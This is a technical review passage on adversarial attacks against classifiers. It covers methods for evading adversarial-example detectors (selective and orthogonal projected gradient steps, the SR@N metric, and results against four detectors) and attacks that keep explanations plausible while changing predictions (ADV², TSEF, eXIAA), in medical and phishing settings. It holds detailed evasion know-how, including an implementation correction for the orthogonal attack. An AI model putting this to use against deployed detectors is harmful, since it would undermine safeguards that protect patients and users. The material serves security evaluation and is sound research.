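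Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why combining the classifier's loss and the detector's score in a weighted sum is a step backwards. Early attacks minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss, and the attacker had to search for the right weight. PGD removed that weight by setting a fixed limit on the length, which works because it is easy to move an image back to the nearest point within that limit. Nobody has a comparably easy way to move an image to the nearest point that a detector accepts, so the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and must again search for the right weight.

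An invented image of two pixels shows why one value of $\lambda$ may not last a whole run. Suppose that at the current point

$$\nabla L = (3, 1), \qquad \nabla g = (-2, 2).$$

A small step against a direction $v$ lowers $L$ if the dot product $v \cdot \nabla L$ is positive, and lowers $g$ if $v \cdot \nabla g$ is positive. The weighted sum has gradient $v = \nabla L + \lambda \nabla g$, so the two products are $10 - 4\lambda$ and $-4 + 8\lambda$. The step lowers both $L$ and $g$ only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5.

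Suppose that later in the run the directions are the same but the detector's gradient is ten times as large. The products become $10 - 40\lambda$ and $-40 + 800\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must now lie between 0.05 and 0.25, a range that doesn't overlap the earlier one. A factor of ten is modest compared with the range Tramèr and colleagues give for the size of the cross-entropy gradient, which runs from $10^{-5}$ or less where a model is confident to about 1 where two classes are nearly tied.

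Some weighted attacks still succeed. A run can recover from steps that set one goal back, and in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a detector's robust accuracy only varied between 20.7% and 23.4% as $\lambda$ went from 0.25 to 1. But a failed weighted attack is weak evidence of the detector's robustness until the attacker has tried other weights.

### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for the typical failure. An attacked image $x'$ has to meet two conditions, $c_1(x') \le 0$ and $c_2(x') \le 0$. The attack wastes part of its budget if it pushes one of these two values well below 0, past some margin $-\alpha$, while the other is still above 0.

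An attack with a poorly chosen $\lambda$ might use its whole budget to lower the detector's score to −5 and still fail because the correct label leads by 0.2. A less extreme score would have been enough to evade the detector and might have left enough budget to change the label.

Some earlier attacks already guarded against this. Feinman and colleagues' second detector checks how closely an image's activations resemble those of training images in the predicted class. To beat it, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then started a new search from it with an added penalty for looking unusual. The penalty drops to 0 once the image looks more typical than half the training images, so the search gains nothing by making it look even more typical.

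### Selective steps

Bryniarski and colleagues turn that precaution into a general rule. Their selective attack never adds $L$ and $g$. At each step it checks the classifier's current answer and follows only one gradient:

$$\text{step against } \begin{cases} \nabla L & \text{if the classifier does not yet answer } t,\\ \nabla g & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

The rule has no $\lambda$, and the relative size of the two gradients no longer determines which goal the attack pursues. Similarly, the loss that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for the class-specific detectors switches from the classifier to the detector once the label has changed. Their loss requires a small margin before the switch, so that the new label isn't too fragile.

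Selective steps can undo each other. In the two-pixel example, $\nabla L \cdot \nabla g = -6 + 2 = -4$. Because the dot product is negative, every step against $\nabla L$ raises $g$, and every step against $\nabla g$ raises $L$. An attack could spend many iterations alternating between crossing the label boundary and lowering the detector's score until the label changes back.

### Orthogonal steps

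The second attack removes the part of each step that does the damage. While the classifier does not yet answer $t$, it steps against the part of $\nabla L$ that is at right angles to $\nabla g$:

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

Once the classifier answers $t$, the attack swaps the roles and steps against

$$\nabla g - \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L.$$

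With the numbers above, $\|\nabla g\|^2 = 8$, so the first formula gives $(3, 1) + 0.5 \cdot (-2, 2) = (2, 2)$. Its dot product with $\nabla g$ is $-4 + 4 = 0$. A step against $(2, 2)$ that is short enough to ignore curvature therefore lowers $L$ and leaves $g$ unchanged. The second formula gives $(-0.8, 2.4)$, and a similarly short step against it lowers $g$ and leaves $L$ unchanged.

The table compares steps of the same L2 length, 0.1.

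| Step against | Direction | Change in $L$ | Change in $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nabla L$ | (3, 1) | −0.32 | +0.13 |
| Part of $\nabla L$ orthogonal to $\nabla g$ | (2, 2) | −0.28 | 0 |
| $\nabla g$ | (−2, 2) | +0.14 | −0.28 |
| Part of $\nabla g$ orthogonal to $\nabla L$ | (−0.8, 2.4) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 1$ | (1, 3) | −0.19 | −0.13 |

Each orthogonal step makes about a tenth less progress on its own goal and doesn't set back the other. The weighted sum also looks good here, because 1 happens to be a suitable $\lambda$. If $\nabla g$ were ten times larger, the weighted step would raise $L$, but the first orthogonal direction would still be (2, 2), because the length of $\nabla g$ cancels out of the formula.

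The formula printed in the 2021 paper doesn't match the text beside it, which says that the result is orthogonal to $\nabla g$. On the usual reading of the notation, the formula subtracts from $\nabla L$ the projection of $\nabla g$ onto $\nabla L$. That gives (4.2, 1.4), which is $\nabla L$ multiplied by 1.4, and a step against it would still raise $g$. Only the version written out above gives a result orthogonal to $\nabla g$. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024), which uses both kinds of step to train detectors, repeats the printed notation, so anyone coding the attack from either paper should check that the result's dot product with $\nabla g$ is zero.

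Orthogonal steps also have weaknesses. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the orthogonal part is zero and the attack cannot move. Exact opposition is unlikely with thousands of pixels, but near-opposition leaves only a short vector. If the gradients broadly agree, a plain step against $\nabla L$ would also lower $g$, and making the step orthogonal removes that benefit. Taking the sign of a step can also break its orthogonality. If $\nabla g$ is $(-1, 2)$, the direction $(2, 1)$ is orthogonal to it, but the sign vector $(1, 1)$ is not. An L∞ attack that takes the sign after the projection therefore loses part of what the projection gained.

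### Success at a fixed false-positive rate

To measure both goals of a joint attack together, Bryniarski and colleagues use the attack success rate at N, or SR@N. The defender sets the detector's threshold so that it wrongly rejects N% of clean images, and SR@N is the share of attacks that then get the target label and pass the detector. An SR@5 of 94% does not show whether the other 6% of attacks missed the target label or were caught by the detector.

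A higher N makes the attack harder. No defender would use the SR@50 setting in practice, because the system would reject half its legitimate inputs. For an attack to succeed at this setting, the detector must score the attacked image as more normal than the median clean image.

If an attack always produced the target label and its images had the same detector scores as clean ones, the detector would reject 5% of them at the first threshold and 50% at the second. SR@5 would then be 95% and SR@50 would be 50%. A result above either benchmark means that the detector rejects a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones at that threshold.

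### The four detectors broken in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues chose four detectors from leading security and machine-learning conferences that nobody had yet broken.

- **Honeypot** (Shan and colleagues, 2020) plants weaknesses in the classifier during training, in the form of small patterns that trigger each label. An attack should drift towards these easy routes, and the detector rejects an image if its activations resemble those that the planted patterns produce.
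- **Dense Layer Analysis**, or DLA (Sperl and colleagues, 2020), passes the activations of the classifier's dense layers to a second network, which has learned to separate clean from attacked images.
- **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector**, or SID (Tian and colleagues, 2021), compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that sees a transformed version of the image. Attacked images should lie near sharply curved boundaries, where the two disagree.
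- **SPAM** (Liu and colleagues, 2019) comes from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It collects statistics on the differences between neighbouring pixels, which a perturbation should disturb.

The first three tests used CIFAR-10, and the fourth used ImageNet. Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. The figures are percentages under L∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.031. The "earlier attacks" column gives success rates, or upper limits on them, that Bryniarski and colleagues took from the original evaluations at the smaller budget.

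| Detector | Earlier attacks | New attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | Orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
| | | Selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
| DLA | at most 13 | Orthogonal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 71.8 |
| | | Selective | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| SID | at most 9 | Orthogonal | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
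| | | Selective | 91.1 | 49.1 | 100 | 88.6 |
| SPAM | 3 | Orthogonal | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

At the usual budget of 0.031, none of the four detectors offers any real protection. Honeypot also fails completely at the smaller budget, where the attack's success rate at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 2% to 100%. Honeypot had detected FGSM almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. The paper's text gives Honeypot's SR@50 as above 99.9%, but the table gives 93% and 92%. The table is the safer source because it has a figure for each setting.

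DLA at the smaller budget is the exception. The best attack reached 83% and 44%, both below the benchmark for images indistinguishable from clean ones, so the detector could still tell some attacked images apart. The paper's summary that accuracy falls to 0% with nothing detected fits the larger budget but not this case.

DLA is also the clearest case for running both attacks. An evaluator who had tried only orthogonal steps would have measured a 37% success rate and concluded that the detector stops most attacks at this budget. On Honeypot and SID, orthogonal steps did better, especially at SR@50. Bryniarski and colleagues give no rule for predicting which attack will work better, and they advise against applying either blindly. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks with an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it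 but still isn't robust.

The designers of Honeypot and DLA checked the adversarial images and confirmed that they worked. For SPAM, Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector because the original code was hard to use and part of it had no useful gradient. They smoothed the step that rounds pixel differences into bins and replaced the original collection of simple classifiers with a small neural network. Their result shows that the pixel statistics are a poor basis for detection, but it is weaker evidence about the exact system that Liu and colleagues published. Bryniarski and colleagues also left out a richer set of statistics from Liu and colleagues' paper, reasoning that it works on the same principle and adds little.

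None of these four detectors uses an explanation. They use activations, outputs or statistics of the input, so the results bear on explanation-based detectors only by structural analogy. ML-LOO, X-Ensemble and the SHAP signatures also turn an image into a score and compare it with a threshold, and both kinds of step work on any score with a usable gradient. The analogy is closest for the SHAP signatures, which come from the classifier's penultimate layer, close to the activations that DLA uses. If a detector inspects a gradient map, its score depends on a derivative of the network, so computing $\nabla g$ means differentiating through the explanation itself.

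## Wrong predictions with plausible explanations

A detector that inspects explanations is useful only if attackers can't give a wrong prediction an ordinary-looking explanation, but several groups have built attacks that do. Others have built attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction. These cause a different kind of harm.

### Changing only the explanation

In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that a perturbation too small to see can greatly alter a gradient map while the label stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) then steered explanations towards a map of their choice while penalising any change in the model's output. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) give the example of a medical system that diagnoses a patient correctly, but whose altered explanation points the doctor to the wrong cause, so the doctor prescribes the wrong treatment.

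Those earlier attacks needed access to the model's weights, and usually many steps. The attack by Pesce and colleagues, eXIAA, takes a single step and needs only the model's probabilities and explanations. For a photograph of a dog, it finds the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat", and picks the cat photograph that the model classifies with the most confidence. It then runs the explanation method on that photograph and keeps the pixel values with the highest scores. At those positions only, it blends the cat into the dog:

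$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the dog's value and $\bar{x}_i$ the cat's. With $\alpha = 0.03$, a value of 0.2 in the dog and 0.8 in the cat becomes 0.218.

No value can change by more than $\alpha$, so this setting stays within the common L∞ budget of 0.031. Pesce and colleagues also tested larger settings, up to 0.15, nearly five times that budget. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP on two ImageNet classifiers. Almost any perturbation changes a gradient map somewhat, but eXIAA changed the explanations much more than random noise did at the same $\alpha$.

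This kind of attack can't get a wrong prediction past a detector, because it leaves the prediction correct. It could instead make the detector reject legitimate images. To defeat an explanation-based detector, the attacker has to change the label without changing the explanation.

### The gradient of a gradient

Keeping a gradient map unchanged is hard because the attack must differentiate the map, which is already a derivative of the network. In a ReLU network, the second derivative of a logit is zero almost everywhere, which probably also protected X-Ensemble's gradient-based sub-detectors.

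A network with one input $x$ and the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ shows the problem. Its gradient map is a single number, which is 0 when $x$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. Raising $x$ from 0.48 to 0.51 would therefore switch the map from 0 to 1. But the map's own gradient at 0.48 is zero, so a gradient attack would not find the switch. A large network has an enormous number of these switches.

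The usual remedy is a smooth substitute for the ReLU, such as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(u + \sqrt{u^2 + \tau}\right),$$

which is almost the same as $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ when $\tau$ is small. With $\tau = 0.0001$, its slope at $u = -0.02$ is about 0.05 instead of 0. The slope is also rising there, at a rate of about 4.5, and this tells the attacker that brightening the input will raise the map. The attacker uses the smooth network only to choose the steps, then checks the finished image on the real network.

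Athalye and colleagues called a general form of this trick backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence forwards unchanged. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces any step that has no usable derivative with a similar function that has one. Ignoring a rounding step, as in the three-pixel example, is the simplest case. A detector based on explanations may contain several such steps, such as keeping only the highest-scoring pixels or turning the map into black and white. The substitute doesn't need to be accurate, as long as its derivative points in a useful direction often enough. However, an attack may fail because the substitute is poor, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence works.

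### ADV²

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, used these ideas in an attack called ADV². It looks for an image $x'$ within the L∞ budget that minimises

$$L(x') + \lambda\,\|E(x') - m\|_2^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants, $E(x')$ is the explanation of the attacked image, and $m$ is the map the attacker wants the explanation to show. This is the familiar weighted sum, with the distance between two maps in place of a detector's score. ADV² uses PGD to minimise it.

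Plain PGD often failed on this loss, for reasons that depended on how the explanation method works. Zhang and colleagues chose four methods that work in very different ways:

| Method | How it produces the map | What ADV² needed |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | Takes the size of the gradient of the class's probability at each pixel | A smooth substitute for the ReLU's derivative |
| CAM | Adds up the activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance to the class | Nothing extra |
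| RTS | Uses a second network that has learned to predict the map in one pass | A further loss term for the inner layers of the second network |
| MASK | Searches, for each image, for a small region whose removal lowers the class's probability | Alternating updates of the map and the image |

For GRAD, ADV² replaces the derivative of the ReLU with

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0,\\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

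As printed, this function drops from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$, which a smoothed step should not do. But it slopes upwards everywhere else, which is what the attack needs. In their tests, it worked much better than a sigmoid curve or the unmodified derivative.

Zhang and colleagues say it is needed because the second derivative is zero throughout. That is exactly true for a logit, but GRAD uses the probability, and the softmax adds some curvature. This may not help an attack much. On the three-pixel cat, the gradient of the cat probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times $(2, -3, 1)$, so an attack can make the whole map brighter or dimmer but can't change which pixels stand out.

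MASK is also hard to attack, because it finds its map by searching, which leaves no formula to differentiate. ADV² keeps a running estimate of the map and improves it with a few gradient steps. It then changes the image, allowing for how the change will affect the map. The estimate drifts, so ADV² runs the real MASK about every 50 iterations to correct it. When ADV² changes the image, it first lowers the label loss. It then looks for the largest step towards the desired map that keeps the model's confidence in the wrong label above a threshold. ADV² is therefore adaptive in both senses against MASK, since it sets its step size from its own progress and takes its loss from the defence.

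The search was also more efficient when ADV² started with an ordinary attack, taking about 400 steps towards the wrong label before it began to repair the explanation.

### How well the maps matched

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each. The attack had to make the classifier output a wrong label picked at random. It succeeded every time with GRAD, CAM and RTS. With MASK it succeeded on 98% of the images for ResNet-50 and 96% for DenseNet-169. Ordinary PGD reached 100% with the same limit of 1,000 iterations, so having to control the explanation as well barely reduced the success rate.

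They aimed for the map of the original, unattacked image and measured how close they came. One measure is the average difference per pixel between the two maps. Another is intersection over union (IoU), which keeps only the highlighted area of each map and divides the overlap by the total area that either map covers. Identical areas score 1 and separate ones 0. For ResNet-50, the results with two of the methods were:

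| Method | Difference, PGD | Difference, ADV² | IoU, PGD | IoU, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The average IoU was above 0.5 for all four methods. Zhang and colleagues count that as plausible, using a threshold taken from object detection. ADV²'s improvement over PGD was smallest for GRAD.

The attack also worked on a competition-winning model for diagnosing skin lesions, where the IoU was above 0.62 for every method. A clinician would see a wrong diagnosis alongside a map that highlights roughly the usual area.

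Zhang and colleagues then added a third goal, evading feature squeezing, the detector that Tao and colleagues had compared with AmI. The version of feature squeezing that smooths the image had caught 99% of the images made to fool RTS, but caught only 3% after the change. The maps stayed as close to the originals as before. Another version, which averages similar patches from different parts of the image, still caught 52% of the images made to fool MASK. The figures are separate for each version, so they don't show how many images would evade all of them.

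These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person can spot an attack by looking at the map. They are less direct evidence about automatic detectors, because similarity to the original map isn't a detection rate, and a detector such as ExAD compares a map with normal maps for the predicted class, not with the original. If ADV² makes a classifier label an elephant as a ping-pong ball but keeps the elephant-shaped map, that map might look quite abnormal for a ping-pong ball. The attacker could instead choose a different $m$, such as the map of a real ping-pong ball. The objective allows this, although the perturbation might have to be larger.

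### Why prediction and explanation come apart

An attacker can change the label while preserving the explanation, even though the explanation is supposed to account for the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the explanation accounts for only part of the model's behaviour, which leaves the classifier and the explanation method partly independent and lets an attacker exploit both at once. They call this the prediction-interpretation gap and consider it one root cause of the vulnerability. To test for it, they picked a wrong label and a target explanation map at random for each image and searched for a perturbation that produced both. If an attacker can choose the label and the map independently, the two can't be tightly linked.

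CAM makes the gap easy to see, because the values in a class's map add up to (approximately) that class's logit. In this invented example, the map has only four regions:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" map before the attack | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "Dog" map before the attack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "Dog" map after the attack | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

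Before the attack, the label is "cat" and the explanation highlights the top left. If the cat total stays at 5, the attack changes the label to "dog", but the explanation still highlights the top left. The label depends on the totals, whereas the explanation a person sees depends on where the values lie, and the two maps are almost identical after rescaling for display. To change the label, the attacker has to raise one total above another but can choose where the increase goes.

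The attacker's freedom probably varies with the explanation method. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, CAM's map on ResNet-50 has only 49 values before enlargement, and the attacker can adjust about 150,000 colour values to control them. A gradient map has as many values as the image itself, which leaves the attacker much less freedom. This may partly explain why ADV² gained least on GRAD, although the awkward second derivative could also be the reason.

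### TSEF and time series

Doctors and engineers also use explanations to check classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Time Series Explanation Fooler (TSEF). This attack searches for a small L∞ perturbation that both changes the prediction to a chosen wrong label and makes the explanation match a reference, usually the stretch of the series that justified the original label.

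They argue that an ordinary attack spoils the explanation because it changes nearly every point in the series. Their theorem concerns one sign step of size $\epsilon$ towards the wrong label. A series has $d$ values in total, and the reference explanation covers a small region $\Omega$ of them. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, the total attribution outside $\Omega$ after the step is on average at least

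$$c\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|),$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the length of the series.

The proof treats each value outside the region separately. It assumes that for at least a share $\eta$ of those values, the step changes the attribution by $\gamma\epsilon$ or more on average. Attribution that was already there and curvature in how the attribution responds could offset this change, so the theorem requires $\epsilon$ to lie in a range where together they remove at most half of it. Each affected value then has an average attribution of at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. There are at least $\eta(d - |\Omega|)$ affected values, so summing their attributions gives the result, with $c = \eta\gamma/2$.

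With invented figures of $\gamma = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each affected value gets at least 0.001. If a series has 400 values and a reference region of 20, the total outside the region is at least 0.19. For a series of 10,200 values, the length of the recordings in one of their datasets, the total is at least 5.1. These small contributions can together blur an explanation that should highlight one short event.

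The theorem gives a reason to try concentrated changes, but it doesn't prove that a joint attack with dense changes must fail, because it covers only a single step that ignores the explanation. It also assumes that this step changes attributions outside the region, which is most of its conclusion. The theorem isn't specific to time series. It would apply equally to a photograph with 150,000 values, where ADV² changes pixels all over the image and still produces the target map.

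TSEF first learns a mask that selects a few connected stretches of the series whose removal would most advance both goals. It then strengthens or weakens some of the frequencies in only these stretches and scales the result to fit the budget. This produces smooth changes in trend or rhythm instead of scattered spikes. TSEF repeats both stages 100 times. Because the mask has to be all-or-nothing when applied but adjustable when learned, TSEF uses a substitute gradient, much like BPDA.

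### What TSEF achieved

The clearest result comes from LowVar, a synthetic dataset with two sensors and 200 time steps. Each series is noisy except for one calm stretch, and the class depends on which sensor has it and on its average level, so the right explanation is known exactly. Wang and colleagues scored explanations by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every value in the reference region ranks above every value outside it.

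The table shows their results for TimeX++, an explanation method designed to highlight coherent stretches of a series. Each cell gives the share of attacks that produced the chosen label, followed by the AUPRC. The SeqComb datasets are also synthetic. In the ECG data, the reference is the part of the heartbeat that cardiologists use for diagnosis.

| Dataset | PGD | ADV² | TSEF | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
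| LowVar | 0.846 / 0.258 | 0.795 / 0.617 | 0.848 / 0.845 | 0.014 / 0.786 |
| SeqComb, one sensor | 0.502 / 0.465 | 0.468 / 0.533 | 0.568 / 0.577 | 0.027 / 0.471 |
| SeqComb, four sensors | 0.745 / 0.484 | 0.735 / 0.630 | 0.789 / 0.661 | 0.090 / 0.452 |
| ECG | 0.946 / 0.639 | 0.935 / 0.705 | 0.951 / 0.713 | 0.093 / 0.636 |

On LowVar, PGD and TSEF change the label equally often. The explanation still highlights the calm stretch after TSEF, but largely stops doing so after PGD. It even scores higher after TSEF than after random noise, which hardly ever changes the label and gives a rough idea of how well the explanation does without an attack.

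LowVar isn't typical, however. On the other three datasets, ordinary PGD left the explanation about as accurate as random noise did (0.639 against 0.636 on the ECG data). The same holds for the two other explanation methods tested. By this measure, an attack that ignores explanations already leaves little for a detector to find. This is a bigger problem for explanation-based detection than TSEF's own gains, which are modest outside LowVar.

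TSEF's lead over ADV² also depends on the classifier. When Wang and colleagues replaced their classifier with TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained model, both attacks changed nearly every label on LowVar, and TSEF's AUPRC was only slightly higher than ADV²'s (0.795 versus 0.776). Most of the improvement over PGD (0.502) came from including the explanation in the loss, and only a little from restricting where the changes go.

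No attack did well on a set of brain recordings, where the aim was to make a seizure look like normal activity. TSEF succeeded only 20% of the time and PGD 19%. With integrated gradients as the explanation, TSEF's AUPRC on LowVar was 0.545, well below its score with TimeX++. The label and explanation scores are also averaged separately, so they don't show how many individual attacks achieved both goals, which the SR@N measure would show for a detector.

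### What the attacker has to know

Both ADV² and TSEF assume a white-box attacker who has the weights of the classifier and of the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker can train a substitute for a classifier by querying it. Many explanation methods need only the classifier, so the attacker could then explain the substitute. They left this attack to later work. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) studied the black-box case in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*.

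TSEF also needs an explanation method that it can differentiate. Wang and colleagues note that methods based on random sampling or on a simple stand-in model would need a different approach, such as attacking a substitute or making many queries. This obstacle can sometimes be overcome, since ADV² succeeded against MASK, which produces its map through a search.

### Combining and stabilising explanations

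Zhang and colleagues found that an image made to fool one explanation method often doesn't fool a method of a different type, and they suggest using several methods together, as ExAD does. But neither this finding nor ExAD's test is much evidence about an attacker who targets all the methods at once. Such an attacker can adjust many more values in the image than a few coarse maps contain. The gradient map would probably be the most useful one to include, because it has many values and its derivative is awkward to work with.

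Another response is to make the explanations more robust. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial interpretation distillation, which includes ADV² images in the training of the explanation method. They report that it narrows the gap between prediction and explanation, and claim only that it may improve robustness. It suits methods with trainable parameters, such as RTS, but not plain gradient maps, which have none of their own. A simpler option is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image to give a steadier result. Zhang and colleagues expect ADV² to extend to SmoothGrad, since the attacker can also average over noisy copies.

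More stable explanations would help the doctor in the eXIAA example, who has a correct diagnosis and needs a map that nobody can distort, but it isn't clear that they would help a detector. A detector works only if the explanation of an attacked image differs from a normal one. If a small perturbation can't change the explanation much, an attack that flips the label will leave the explanation looking normal without any extra effort from the attacker. A detector needs an explanation that changes whenever the label changes and that an attacker can't then change back, and stability alone provides neither property.

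### Models that explain themselves

The gap might close if the explanation were part of the decision. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) built a model that works this way, XSEC, for data such as the properties of a web page or a PDF file. During training, XSEC learns ten typical patterns, called prototypes, for each class, and a mask for each prototype that selects a few input features. To classify a web page, it applies each mask, uses a small network to convert the selected features into a list of numbers, and measures how similar that list is to the prototype. The final layer uses only these similarity scores to classify the page.

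The explanation uses the same scores. XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, multiplies each one's mask by its score, and adds the results. Suppose there are four features, and the two best matches have scores of 3 and 2 and masks of $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. The importance of the features is then $(5, 2, 3, 0)$. XSEC was slightly less accurate than the best ordinary network, classifying 93.9% of the pages in a phishing dataset correctly compared with 96.5%.

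Shreekumar and colleagues attacked XSEC's labels and its explanations separately, both on the phishing data. In the attack on labels, they compared it with ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype-based network designed for images. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSEC | 14.5 | 14.7 | 47.0 | 52.2 |
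| ProtoPNet | 28.4 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 84.2 |

XSEC does better than ProtoPNet under PGD, but PGD is barely stronger than FGSM against XSEC. This could be harmless, because the training limits how fast XSEC's inner network can change, and one step is about as good as many if the model is nearly linear. But PGD could also have got stuck, so the result needs confirming with a stronger attack.

To attack the explanations, they adapted Dombrowski and colleagues' method, changing the explanation as much as possible while preserving the label. The cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. Part of that difference arises because LIME's explanations vary from run to run even without an attack. On the same dataset, two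 runs on identical inputs agreed on only 56% of the ten most important features.

Neither test is a joint attack, but XSEC's design suggests that one might be easy. The masks are fixed after training, so every page that XSEC labels "legitimate" gets an explanation made from the ten "legitimate" masks. If an attacker gets a phishing page into that class, its explanation will therefore highlight the same features that explanations of legitimate pages usually do. Only the similarity scores could reveal the attack, and the attacker could include those in the loss.

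XSEC can also give a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction when no attacker is involved. In a dataset of network traffic, most harmless connections have a value of 31 for a field called minimum time to live. XSEC labelled a malicious connection with that value harmless, and its explanation listed the field among the most important features. The explanation correctly described a wrong decision. Shreekumar and colleagues reasonably suggest that such explanations can help an analyst diagnose errors. They don't claim that their tests establish general robustness to adaptive attacks on explanations, and they leave that question to future work.

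## Why robust models have clearer gradients

Adversarial training can also make a network easier to explain, although it rewards only correct labels on perturbed images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed the loss gradients of image classifiers pixel by pixel. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, but those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

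Whether training for clear gradients can in turn make a network robust depends on why robust networks have clear gradients in the first place.

### Dropping the fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the features a network relies on. In their simplified dataset, each example is labelled +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features are almost pure noise, but the average of each is shifted slightly towards the label.

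Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Their mean then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this mean beats one that uses only the strong feature, which has 95% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the mean, and the first classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so the second classifier keeps its accuracy.

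Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers that ignore the weak features. The first classifier's gradient is spread over 10,000 features, while the second's highlights one. In a photograph, the weak features would be faint patterns across many pixels. People ignore such patterns too, so Tsipras and colleagues expect robust networks to rely on features closer to those people see. They found some support in linear classifiers for MNIST, where the ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly informative pixels and the robust one did not.

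In this dataset, the clearer gradients of a robust model come with lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Any classifier with 99% accuracy on those inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19% at that budget.

### Alignment and distance

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, turned "the gradient resembles the image" into a number and related it to robustness. Their result needs five quantities, with all lengths in the L2 norm:

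- $s(x)$ is the predicted class's lead, in logits, over the class with the nearest decision boundary.
- $g$ is the gradient of $s$ with respect to the image $x$.
- $d(x) = s(x)/\|g\|$ is the distance to the linearised boundary, which is where the boundary would be if the network stayed linear all the way there.
- $a(x) = |x \cdot g|/\|g\|$ is the alignment. It equals the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient.
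- $C$ is the size of the part of the lead that comes from the network's biases, the constants that its neurons add to their inputs.

A ReLU network is linear in patches, so the lead splits into $s(x) = x \cdot g + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the bias part and $C = |\beta|$. Dividing by $\|g\|$, and using the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, gives the theorem:

$$d(x) \le a(x) + \frac{C}{\|g\|}.$$

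A linear classifier with two inputs shows what the bound allows. The image is $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.

| Gradient | Bias | Lead | Distance | Alignment | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, −2) | 0 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (3, 4) | −24 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 9.8 |
| (4, −3) | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Without a bias, distance and alignment are equal, and both are largest when the gradient points exactly along the image. The three-pixel cat also has no bias, so its distance and alignment are equal, at 0.107. Its gradient is about 83 degrees from the image.

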